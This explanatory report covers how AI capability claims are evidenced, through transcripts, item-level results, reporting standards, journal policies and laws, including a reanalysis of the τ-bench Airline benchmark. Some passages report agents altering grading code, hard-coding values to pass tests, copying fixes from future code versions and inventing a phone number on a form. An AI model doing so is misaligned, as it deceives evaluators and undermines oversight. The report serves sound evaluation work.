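# Releasing transcripts, code and evaluation data to support AI capability claims

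## What a capability claim says and what could back it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a stated task under stated conditions. Examples are a company's announcement that its new model passes a medical exam and a mathematician's report that a chatbot proved a lemma. Some claimants publish only a percentage, while others publish a full archive of everything the system did. People act on the claims either way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that test scores shape decisions about releasing, funding and deploying AI systems.

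The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions are therefore part of a capability claim, and a claim that leaves them out is hard to prove wrong. If an outsider tries the system and it fails, the claimant can always answer that the outsider set it up differently.

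### Models, agents and tests

A model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a written question, into an output. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones, with little human help. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and loops that turns a model into an agent. An agent's score always measures the model and the scaffold together.

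A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. The test harness is the software that runs the agent on those tasks, records what happens and grades the results. Sources use "harness" inconsistently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates an "evaluation harness" (the testing software) from an "agent harness" (the scaffold). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "agent harness" for everything the model needs but does not supply itself. So when a company reports that a new harness raised its score, a reader has to find out whether the agent got better tools or the grading changed.

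A transcript, also called a log, is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and the grading. It is distinct from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's transcript ends with a statement that the flight is booked, but the airline's database has no reservation.

Evaluation data consists of the test tasks, answer keys, grading rules and results. Item-level results give the outcome of every attempt at every task, which an average score doesn't show. Contamination occurs when test tasks or answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up. Developers usually publish scores in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which accompanies a model's release and describes its abilities and risks.

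Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's best performance. It can matter as much as the choice of model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, describes two elicitation errors in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers miss abilities the model has if they make too little effort, and they measure how well they fitted the test if they tune too much on the test questions themselves.

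### Four kinds of claim

The narrowest capability claim is a score on a test. Read literally, "82% on this benchmark" describes a past result. It is false if grading the same answers correctly gives a different number, or if a careful rerun gives a very different score. Item-level results, grading rules, settings and transcripts are all evidence for or against it.

Grading deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for agent runs, lists 37 discrepancies in evaluators' reporting rules, five of which come from scoring the same output or run in two ways. Mistakes can also lower an AI's score. Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check τ-bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and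 errors in the database or the grading. After they removed those tasks and recalculated the results, the average share of tasks that 13 agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Even a correct benchmark score may not measure the ability the benchmark is named for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an 82% score does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability unless somebody has checked how well the grading tracks that capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as reasoning, often ranked the models no more alike than two meant to measure different things.

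Another kind of claim is that an AI achieved a single feat, such as proving a particular theorem or finding a particular flaw in a piece of software. One real success is enough to support this claim, even if the AI failed on many other problems. A gap in the proof, a software flaw that turns out to be harmless, or evidence that a person did the decisive part would refute it. So would an earlier publication of the same result, if the claimant called it new. The main record is the proof or the reported flaw itself, which experts can inspect, followed by the transcript and a list of every point at which a human intervened.

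Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a list in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with five human interventions. Apple's rules or a software crash forced four of them, and the fifth came when the agent could not find login details that it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody could have learned from seeing the app on sale.

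Claims about feats also need precise wording. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics said it fell well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both could be right, because nobody had settled which claim the compiler was supposed to support. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests that reports of scientific results state the raw AI output, who or what evaluated it, the evidence obtained, the level of claim it supports, and why it does not yet support a stronger one.

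Comparing an AI with people requires measuring both, and either measurement can be wrong. A claim that an AI is "better than a radiologist" fails if the radiologists were trainees, had less time than usual, or worked without their normal tools. The relevant records therefore include who the people were, how the testers recruited and paid them, and how each person did on each task. NAAIMES advises that human baselines should be statistically robust, which those based on a handful of volunteers rarely will be. An uplift study instead compares people who have the AI with people who do not. An AI that loses to experts when it works alone may still make novices much better, so evidence for one comparison is poor evidence for the other.

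The broadest claims are about performance in real use, for example that an agent handles customer complaints or saves engineers time. Poor results in the field would disprove them, even if test results were good. The most relevant evidence is records of actual use, including complaints, corrections, costs and abandoned jobs, which customers often hold. Test scores bear on such claims only indirectly. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in public software projects, counts a solution as correct if the project's tests pass. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the projects' maintainers would not accept half of these solutions. In their own airline study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar reliability scores, but pushy customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules. Tests can also understate how well an agent would do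 in real use. An agent may fail a test because a website blocked it, a problem that a human colleague would fix in seconds.

### The claimant holds the evidence

In all four cases, the person making the claim usually has records that the reader lacks. A developer picks the benchmarks, writes the prompts, runs the tests and decides which results to publish. It also gains customers or investment if people believe the claim.

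A claim can mislead even when the claimant is honest. If a team adjusts its prompts until the score stops rising, and reports its score on the same questions it used for tuning, that score is too high, but readers can't tell from the score alone. NAAIMES calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Selection can mislead in a similar way when the claim is about feats. Ten solved problems are stronger evidence if the AI tried 12 than if it tried 1,000. Often only the claimant knows this denominator, the number of problems or attempts behind the published successes.

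*The novelty exposed* (2026) gives some idea of how much readers have to rely on the developer. It examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. In eight of the reports, the developers reran the rival models under a single set-up. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere, so a gap between two models' scores may reflect different test procedures. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Open-weight models are the easier case, because outsiders with enough computing power can download and test them. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer also controls what outsiders can test.

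Kirgis and colleagues complain that the usual model release "asks the public to trust benchmark results without evidence." That is a little strong, since a score is some evidence, but the reader has no way to check it. Self-interest explains only part of this, because leaving out details is also a habit of the field. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked at 5,079 reported results on MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For most of the models, every result came from third parties with no model of their own to promote in that comparison.

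### What to ask, and how to check

A reader can ask four separate questions about any capability claim: whether the result is real, whether the AI produced it, how often the AI succeeds, and whether the result holds under other conditions.

Checking that a result is correct doesn't establish what the AI did to produce it. A proof can be checked without knowing how much the AI contributed. An agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the repair or copied it from a later version of the same code, and the tests pass in both cases. Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases of agents finding future versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

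Two measures of how often a system succeeds can produce very different figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of getting three attempts in a row right is only about 42%, while its chance of at least one success in three is close to certain. El Filali and Bedar write that "a single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing." That is nearly true for a customer-service agent but wrong for a theorem, where one correct output is the whole achievement.

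A success may depend on a particular scaffold, a generous budget, or cooperative users. Only tests under other conditions can show whether the model would still succeed.

Someone can reproduce the result behind a capability claim by running the test again, or audit it by reading the records of the original run. Or the reader can take it on trust.

Results from AI agents are hard to reproduce. Outputs vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests on their servers, and different providers may serve nominally the same model with different abilities. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids commercial products as scaffolds because nobody can reproduce a score once the company updates the product. Reruns can also be expensive. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000 and the C compiler about $20,000. A realistic rerun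 aims for a similar success rate over many attempts, and a single feat may never happen again in the same way.

An audit can catch things that a rerun would miss. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests many agents on shared benchmarks, researchers searched the transcripts automatically, found that data had leaked to one agent, and threw out its results. A rerun with the same leak would have reproduced the invalid score. But an audit can only check what is in the records, and the claimant decides what goes into them. Long tasks can also produce transcripts of hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so even a diligent auditor reads only a sample or has another AI do the reading.

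When outsiders can neither rerun a test nor see its records, they can only trust the claimant. That trust can be reasonable, for instance when the claimant has been right before and would be harmed by being wrong. But it is a judgment about the claimant and adds no information about the test.

### An example: 35 successes in 50 tasks

Suppose a company announces that its agent solves 70% of software tasks that would take a skilled programmer about a day. The company explains in a footnote that the agent succeeded at 35 out of 50 tasks, but publishes nothing else.

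That sentence combines several kinds of claim. The 35 out of 50 is a score. "Day-long" depends on a measurement of how long the tasks take people. Using "solves" in the present tense, without limiting it to the 50 tasks, may lead customers to expect the same rate on their own work.

An outsider who wanted to judge the claim would need to see:

- the 50 tasks, with an account of where they came from, who chose them, and whether the company tried others and dropped them;
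- how the company arrived at "day-long": whether programmers actually did the tasks, how many of them, and how much their times varied, or whether somebody guessed;
- the grading rules, and some check that a solution which passes is one that a working programmer would accept;
- the result for each task, including the number of attempts, since 35 tasks solved at the first try and 35 solved at least once in ten tries are different achievements;
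- the transcripts, failures included, with a note of any human help;
- the exact model version, scaffold, settings, time limit and spending limit, and whether customers get the same ones;
- whether the agent had internet access, and whether the tasks or their solutions were online before the model's training ended;
- which tasks the engineers used while they were tuning the agent, and whether any of the 50 were among them.

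The company could release some of this quickly, such as the model version and the number of attempts. It has more reason to withhold the tasks, because later models may be trained on them once they are public. NAAIMES itself lists keeping questions and answers private as a way to reduce this contamination.

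## What reporting standards, publishers and laws ask for

No general rule requires the company in that example to publish anything on the list. The most detailed requirements are in voluntary standards. Most of the relevant laws concern catastrophic risk, and some require developers to send the evidence to a regulator rather than publish it.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Most of the criteria would suit a coding test just as well, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

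Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a whole point. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper.

Three criteria cover how the test relates to a danger. The developer names the ability the test measures and the threat it bears on, including the kind of attacker it has in mind. It states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those cut-offs before running the test. In an example entry, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would rule out expert-level troubleshooting in the laboratory. The developer also publishes at least one sample question with an answer and notes whether it is typical.

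Nine criteria cover the building and grading of the test. The model report should give:

- the number of questions and, if the developer used only some of them, how it picked those;
- the answer format and scoring method, with any departure from what the test's designers recommend;
- who wrote the answer key or grading rules, and who checked them;
- if people graded the answers, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them;
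- their instructions, whether they knew which answers came from a machine, and how they settled disagreements;
- how often they agreed;
- if another AI model did the grading, which one, and any changes to it;
- its instructions and an example of its prompt;
- whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader.

The identity of an automated grader matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, such graders can favor models from their own family.

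On elicitation, the developer states which model version it tested and how that version differs from the released one. It lists the active safeguards and describes any attempts to get around them. It also describes the prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling method. Full marks for this last criterion require the time or token limits, the randomness setting and, if possible, sample prompts, so a bare mention of "custom fine-tuning" would not earn them.

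Three more criteria concern the scores. The developer should choose suitable summary figures, usually the average and the maximum, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. It should also report a margin of error and the number of runs. Finally, it should either report results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards or more tools, or state that it tested none.

Five criteria cover comparisons, though no test has to meet all five. A developer that compares the model with people should describe the participants and how it recruited them, report their scores, note any differences between their test and the model's, and state the time, resources and incentives they had. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another yardstick, such as thresholds set by an expert panel.

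The remaining five items apply to the model report as a whole. The developer gives its conclusion about the model's abilities and risk, with the evidence that led to it. It states what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered those criteria beforehand. It predicts how performance may improve over the next three to six months. It also discloses how much time its safety staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. These last two items take only a sentence or two to write, but a company that rushed a release has a reason to leave them out.

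STREAM does not ask developers to publish anything they believe would endanger national security or reveal proprietary methods. Developers can black out the pathogen and laboratory steps in a sample question. A developer that omits a sensitive detail altogether can still get credit for it if it confirms in the model report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for it. This arrangement is sensible, but readers have to trust the third party's competence and independence, and the developer still decides what counts as sensitive.

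STREAM also scores only how well a test is reported, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see that it is poor.

### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the scores measure what the companies disclosed unprompted.

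OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also combined the best entry for each criterion from any of the three companies. This composite fully met only 8 of 23 criteria, partly met 8 and failed 7. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the model.

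Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave its models the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, in a format with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio had not yet published it. But a reader who knew about the easier format would have had reason to doubt that the two models were equally good.

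Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken one test in a harder format. This finding is much more striking than an improvement over earlier models, and it required no new testing of Gemini.

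All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they admit that other people could score some items differently. For most tests, two of them scored separately, then the whole group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The model reports they scored are about a year and a half old. The scores may make the industry look better than it was at the time, because the researchers chose companies that already published a lot, and some rivals had released no model report. The researchers had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed.

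### Who did the testing

STREAM covers the test much more thoroughly than the testers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for the missing context. It has six headings:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the findings will be out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access to the model, computing power, time and money they had;
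- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how a reader can send a correction.

Under every heading, the evaluators are supposed to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Evaluators did reasonably well at stating what they tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They did badly at reporting their access and resources (0.35) and how they were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people who supplied human baselines. None of the reports stated when its findings would expire, a serious gap because developers keep updating their models.

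The scale is coarse, and a low score on selection means less when a company tested its own model, because readers already know that the testers share the company's interests. A low score matters more for outside evaluators. The developer decides whether they get access, so readers need to know how much access they had and what they agreed to in return.

*Evaluation Cards* presents software that gathers what people have already published about models, benchmarks and test runs, puts it in a common format, and flags what is missing. Its creators took this approach because they expect few evaluators to fill in another form, since earlier forms of this kind never caught on widely. By mid-2026 the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are present, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported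 the score, and whether other sources disagree. It does not assign grades.

About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and the randomness setting from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, no entry recorded the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent. When developers and outsiders had both reported a model's result on a benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark had about a tenth of the documentation that the format provides for.

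These figures probably overstate the secrecy somewhat. A field may be empty in every entry because nobody has adopted the format yet. The database may also miss a setting that a developer mentions deep in a long PDF, because it draws on leaderboards, converted test logs and volunteer contributions. Still, a detail that hard to find is of little use to someone comparing models.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, scores came only from the developer or only from outsiders. More than one organization had published a score on the same metric in 181 cases, and in about half of those (94), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that the software uses.

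### Advice from governments

Canada's federal industry department (ISED), which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends as much transparency as possible by default in its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks every evaluator to disclose at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

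A model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Product announcements commonly report differences of that size, often without a confidence interval.

ISED also asks for details that are easy to forget, such as the date of the questions. The correct answer to "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" depends on when somebody wrote the answer key. If a model did the grading, the evaluator should report the model's version and prompt, and the extent to which people checked its grading.

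The same guidance recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous test data, methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. The public gets enough to understand the results, governments and other trusted bodies may get sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need the full list of weaknesses to fix them. Instead of releasing a dangerous dataset, the evaluator publishes a description of how it created and validated the data, perhaps with invented examples.

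The Canadian advice from ISED is less strict than STREAM in one respect. It permits evaluators to share secret material with trusted bodies, whereas a developer earns its marks under STREAM only if an independent party vouches for what it left out. If an evaluation follows only the ISED advice, readers may have no outside confirmation of the hidden part.

In the United States, the main guidance on benchmark tests is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators following the draft should consider publishing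 item-level results as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice", but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a precondition for judging an agent's safety. They also want a warning that a single run does not establish that an agent can do something reliably.

NAAIMES based its July 2026 guide on the NIST draft and added more about elicitation. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading between runs record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see how much of a score came from the model and how much from these changes.

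NIST is also drafting templates for the documents that developers publish about their models and data. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), comments closed on September 16, and NIST plans to pass a final version to a standards organization. Adoption would be voluntary, but NIST specifies that a claim of conformity is valid only if the document meets every applicable requirement.

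### Conferences and journals

Scientific publishers have more power over authors than any voluntary standard does because they can refuse to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Under its 2025 rules, the organizers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their experiments, code, data and statistics, and briefly justify their answers.

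The conference allows wide exceptions. Authors may answer "no" to the question about releasing code and data, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark. If only registered users can access a model, the conference asks that other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results, but it does not require authors to release the model.

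*Nature* and its sister journals have stricter written policies. As a condition of publication, authors must make their data, code and protocols available to readers promptly and "without undue qualifications". They must tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit the paper, and must give editors and reviewers, on request, any new code central to the main claims. The editors judge the reasons for withholding code and may reject the paper.

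Journals may also accept an author's reasons for withholding code. In May 2024 *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, with a description of the algorithm instead of the code. Many scientists protested, and the company released the code for non-commercial use that November. The journal's rule was therefore negotiable, at least for a famous laboratory with a result that the journal wanted.

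Most claims about new commercial models never go through a journal. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers often write their model reports in the style of scientific papers but leave out basic details of their methods. An abstract, charts and a long list of references don't show that any reviewer has asked for the data.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must document how they evaluated the model and what they found, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a model report that includes evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. NAAIMES notes that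 the code also requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat it).

Most of this evidence goes only to the regulator. Signatories publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it. Developers of general-purpose models must comply with the Act whether or not they sign, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

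Staufer and colleagues examined the legal regimes of Brazil, China, the EU, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only the EU's, which they assessed using a late draft of the code, addressed everything in their template. Of the 21 laws, official guidelines and company policies they studied, only two called for evaluators to disclose their access and resources.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish more. Those with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework. When they release a new such model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A company may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep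 the full text for five years. It must send summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it is similar to the Californian law and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

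Neither state requires transcripts, test questions or item-level results, and the summary they do require could be a few paragraphs long. Because the laws address danger, a company can announce the world's best model for mathematics or tax advice without publishing any supporting evidence and not break any of them.

Advertising law covers AI capability claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it when making it. If an advertiser claims a particular kind of support, for example by saying "tests prove", it must have at least that level of support. The rule is decades old and applies to AI as it does to other products.

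In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The company had built the tool on a model trained to classify academic writing, but marketed it for blog posts and many other kinds of text. The accuracy claim failed because it left out the conditions it depended on. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. It carried no fine, though breaking an FTC order can lead to civil penalties.

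The law requires a developer to have evidence for its claims but not to publish it. Customers and rivals have no right to see the evidence, and the FTC normally examines it only when it suspects a problem. A developer can therefore comply with a careful test that it keeps secret, even though readers of its announcement can't check the claim.

### Form and substance

A company could answer every question on a checklist and still mislead readers, either by choosing an easy test and describing it accurately or by lying. Staufer and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from a disclosure alone whether it is accurate, and that the paperwork takes time away from testing, especially at small organizations. ISED warns that overly rigid requirements may encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a reason for better reporting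 standards. But the case also shows the limits of such standards, since Volkswagen had the paperwork and the passing results, and outside researchers had to measure emissions on the road to expose the discrepancy.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers difficult by asking narrow questions. A developer can answer a request to "describe how the test was developed" with a paragraph of generalities, but it has to answer yes or no when asked whether anybody independent reviewed the answer key. A false answer is then a specific lie that a former employee or a regulator can prove. Staufer and colleagues make a similar point about other industries, where formal scrutiny and lawsuits deal with fraud once there is a written statement to test. The California laws and the FTC's rule give some of those statements legal weight.

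The 2025 model reports also suggest that seemingly clerical details often affect what results mean, as the answer format of a virology test and a missing row of human scores both did. A low STREAM score is a good reason to withhold judgment on a claim, because the reader lacks the information needed to check it, but a high score is not evidence that the claim is true.

| Source | What it asks for | Who receives it | Penalty |
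|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | 28 details of tests for chemical and biological risk | Public; sensitive details to an independent party | None |
| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Evaluators' identity, access, pay, methods and review | Readers of the evaluation | None |
| ISED | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | Public, trusted bodies or developer, depending on sensitivity | None |
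| AI 800-2 draft, from NIST | Item-level results, transcripts, qualified claims | Readers of the evaluation | None |
| NeurIPS | Completed checklist; some path to verification | Reviewers and readers | Rejection if the checklist is missing |
| *Nature* | Data, and code central to the claims | Editors and reviewers, then readers | Possible rejection |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluation methods and results; samples from signatories | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
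| California SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Public; state emergency office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework; incident reports | Public; state for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC advertising rule | A reasonable basis for the claim before advertising it | FTC, if it investigates | Order; civil penalties for breaking it |

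## Releasing transcripts

A reader who sees only an agent's score knows how many tasks it passed but can only guess how it passed them. Kirgis and colleagues make the fullest case for publishing full transcripts. Much of the practical experience comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test leading models.

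### What a complete transcript holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution may take anywhere from a few steps to thousands. The outputs include the reason the run stopped, the material the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision.

Each part missing from a transcript prevents some check. Without the full instructions, a reader can't tell whether a shortcut was allowed. Without the tools' replies, a reader can't distinguish an agent that failed from an agent with broken tools, or see that an answer came from a web page. If the grader's decision is missing, a correct answer that the grader rejected looks like any other failure. Without the outcome of each run, a reader can count how often agents did something odd but can't tell whether it helped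 them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the AI models CAISI uses to review transcripts struggled to infer whether a run had succeeded until staff gave them the result separately.

The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, and may conflict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a web-search test with instructions for agents to return a blank if they could not find the answer. The scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

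Transcripts also reveal undocumented settings. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setting was preferred.

### What a pass or fail mark hides

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared what they found with reports from professional evaluators. They sorted the problems by which inference each one undermines: from the score to the agent's ability, from that ability to real use, or from ability to safe use.

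Scores can be too high. Agents have found the answers online, hard-coded values that passed the tests, and altered the grading code to report success. These agents showed some skill, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

Scores can just as easily be too low. A team at Transluce, a research nonprofit, improved an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% simply by installing missing software packages. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the automatic grader was too strict about numerical answers. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard website lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with the automatic grader and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. The Princeton team declared the benchmark solved based on the higher score.

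A correct score may still be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cyberattack tests in which success kept rising with the amount of text the model could process, up to 50 million tokens. A test with a lower limit therefore understates what an attacker could achieve by letting the same model process more text. A very low score can also hide progress, for example when agents complete parts of a hard task and test their own work but rarely finish the whole task.

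A score also doesn't show whether an agent caused harm. A web agent that leaks a customer's credit card number scores zero, the same as one that gives up. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent can also break the rules and still get the correct result. If the rules require it to ask before booking, an agent that books the right flight without asking may score the same as one that asks.

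Some people object that evaluators should count any success and not dictate how an agent achieves it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict behavior elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may disappear if the set-up changes slightly. Their argument is persuasive for most benchmark scores, but less so where the same shortcut would be available on the job. For example, a programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed the bug should use the fix.

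Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory the objection that better tests would make reading transcripts unnecessary, but they doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. CAISI's experience supports their doubt, since it closed loopholes and rewrote vague rules in its own tests only after finding the problems in transcripts.

### The airline study in full

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, and their study is the best worked example of reading transcripts to check a score. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the same simple scaffold. Each agent had to talk to a simulated customer, consult and change a database, and follow a written policy.

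The researchers first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Worse results from more capable agents can reveal a faulty task, because an agent that follows the written policy exactly will fail if the answer key contradicts it. The researchers then gave two AI models the instructions, the transcript, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the mark, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. They then checked each task by hand. Nine tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

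Removing those tasks nearly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half. The new figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks were judged faulty. Dropping any task that agents fail will raise the average, even if the task is fair but hard, and the researchers began their search among the tasks that agents failed.

After finishing their review, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that a team at Amazon had already checked the benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on their own list. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. This agreement reasonably supports the claim that the original scores were far too low, though 40.0% is only an estimate.

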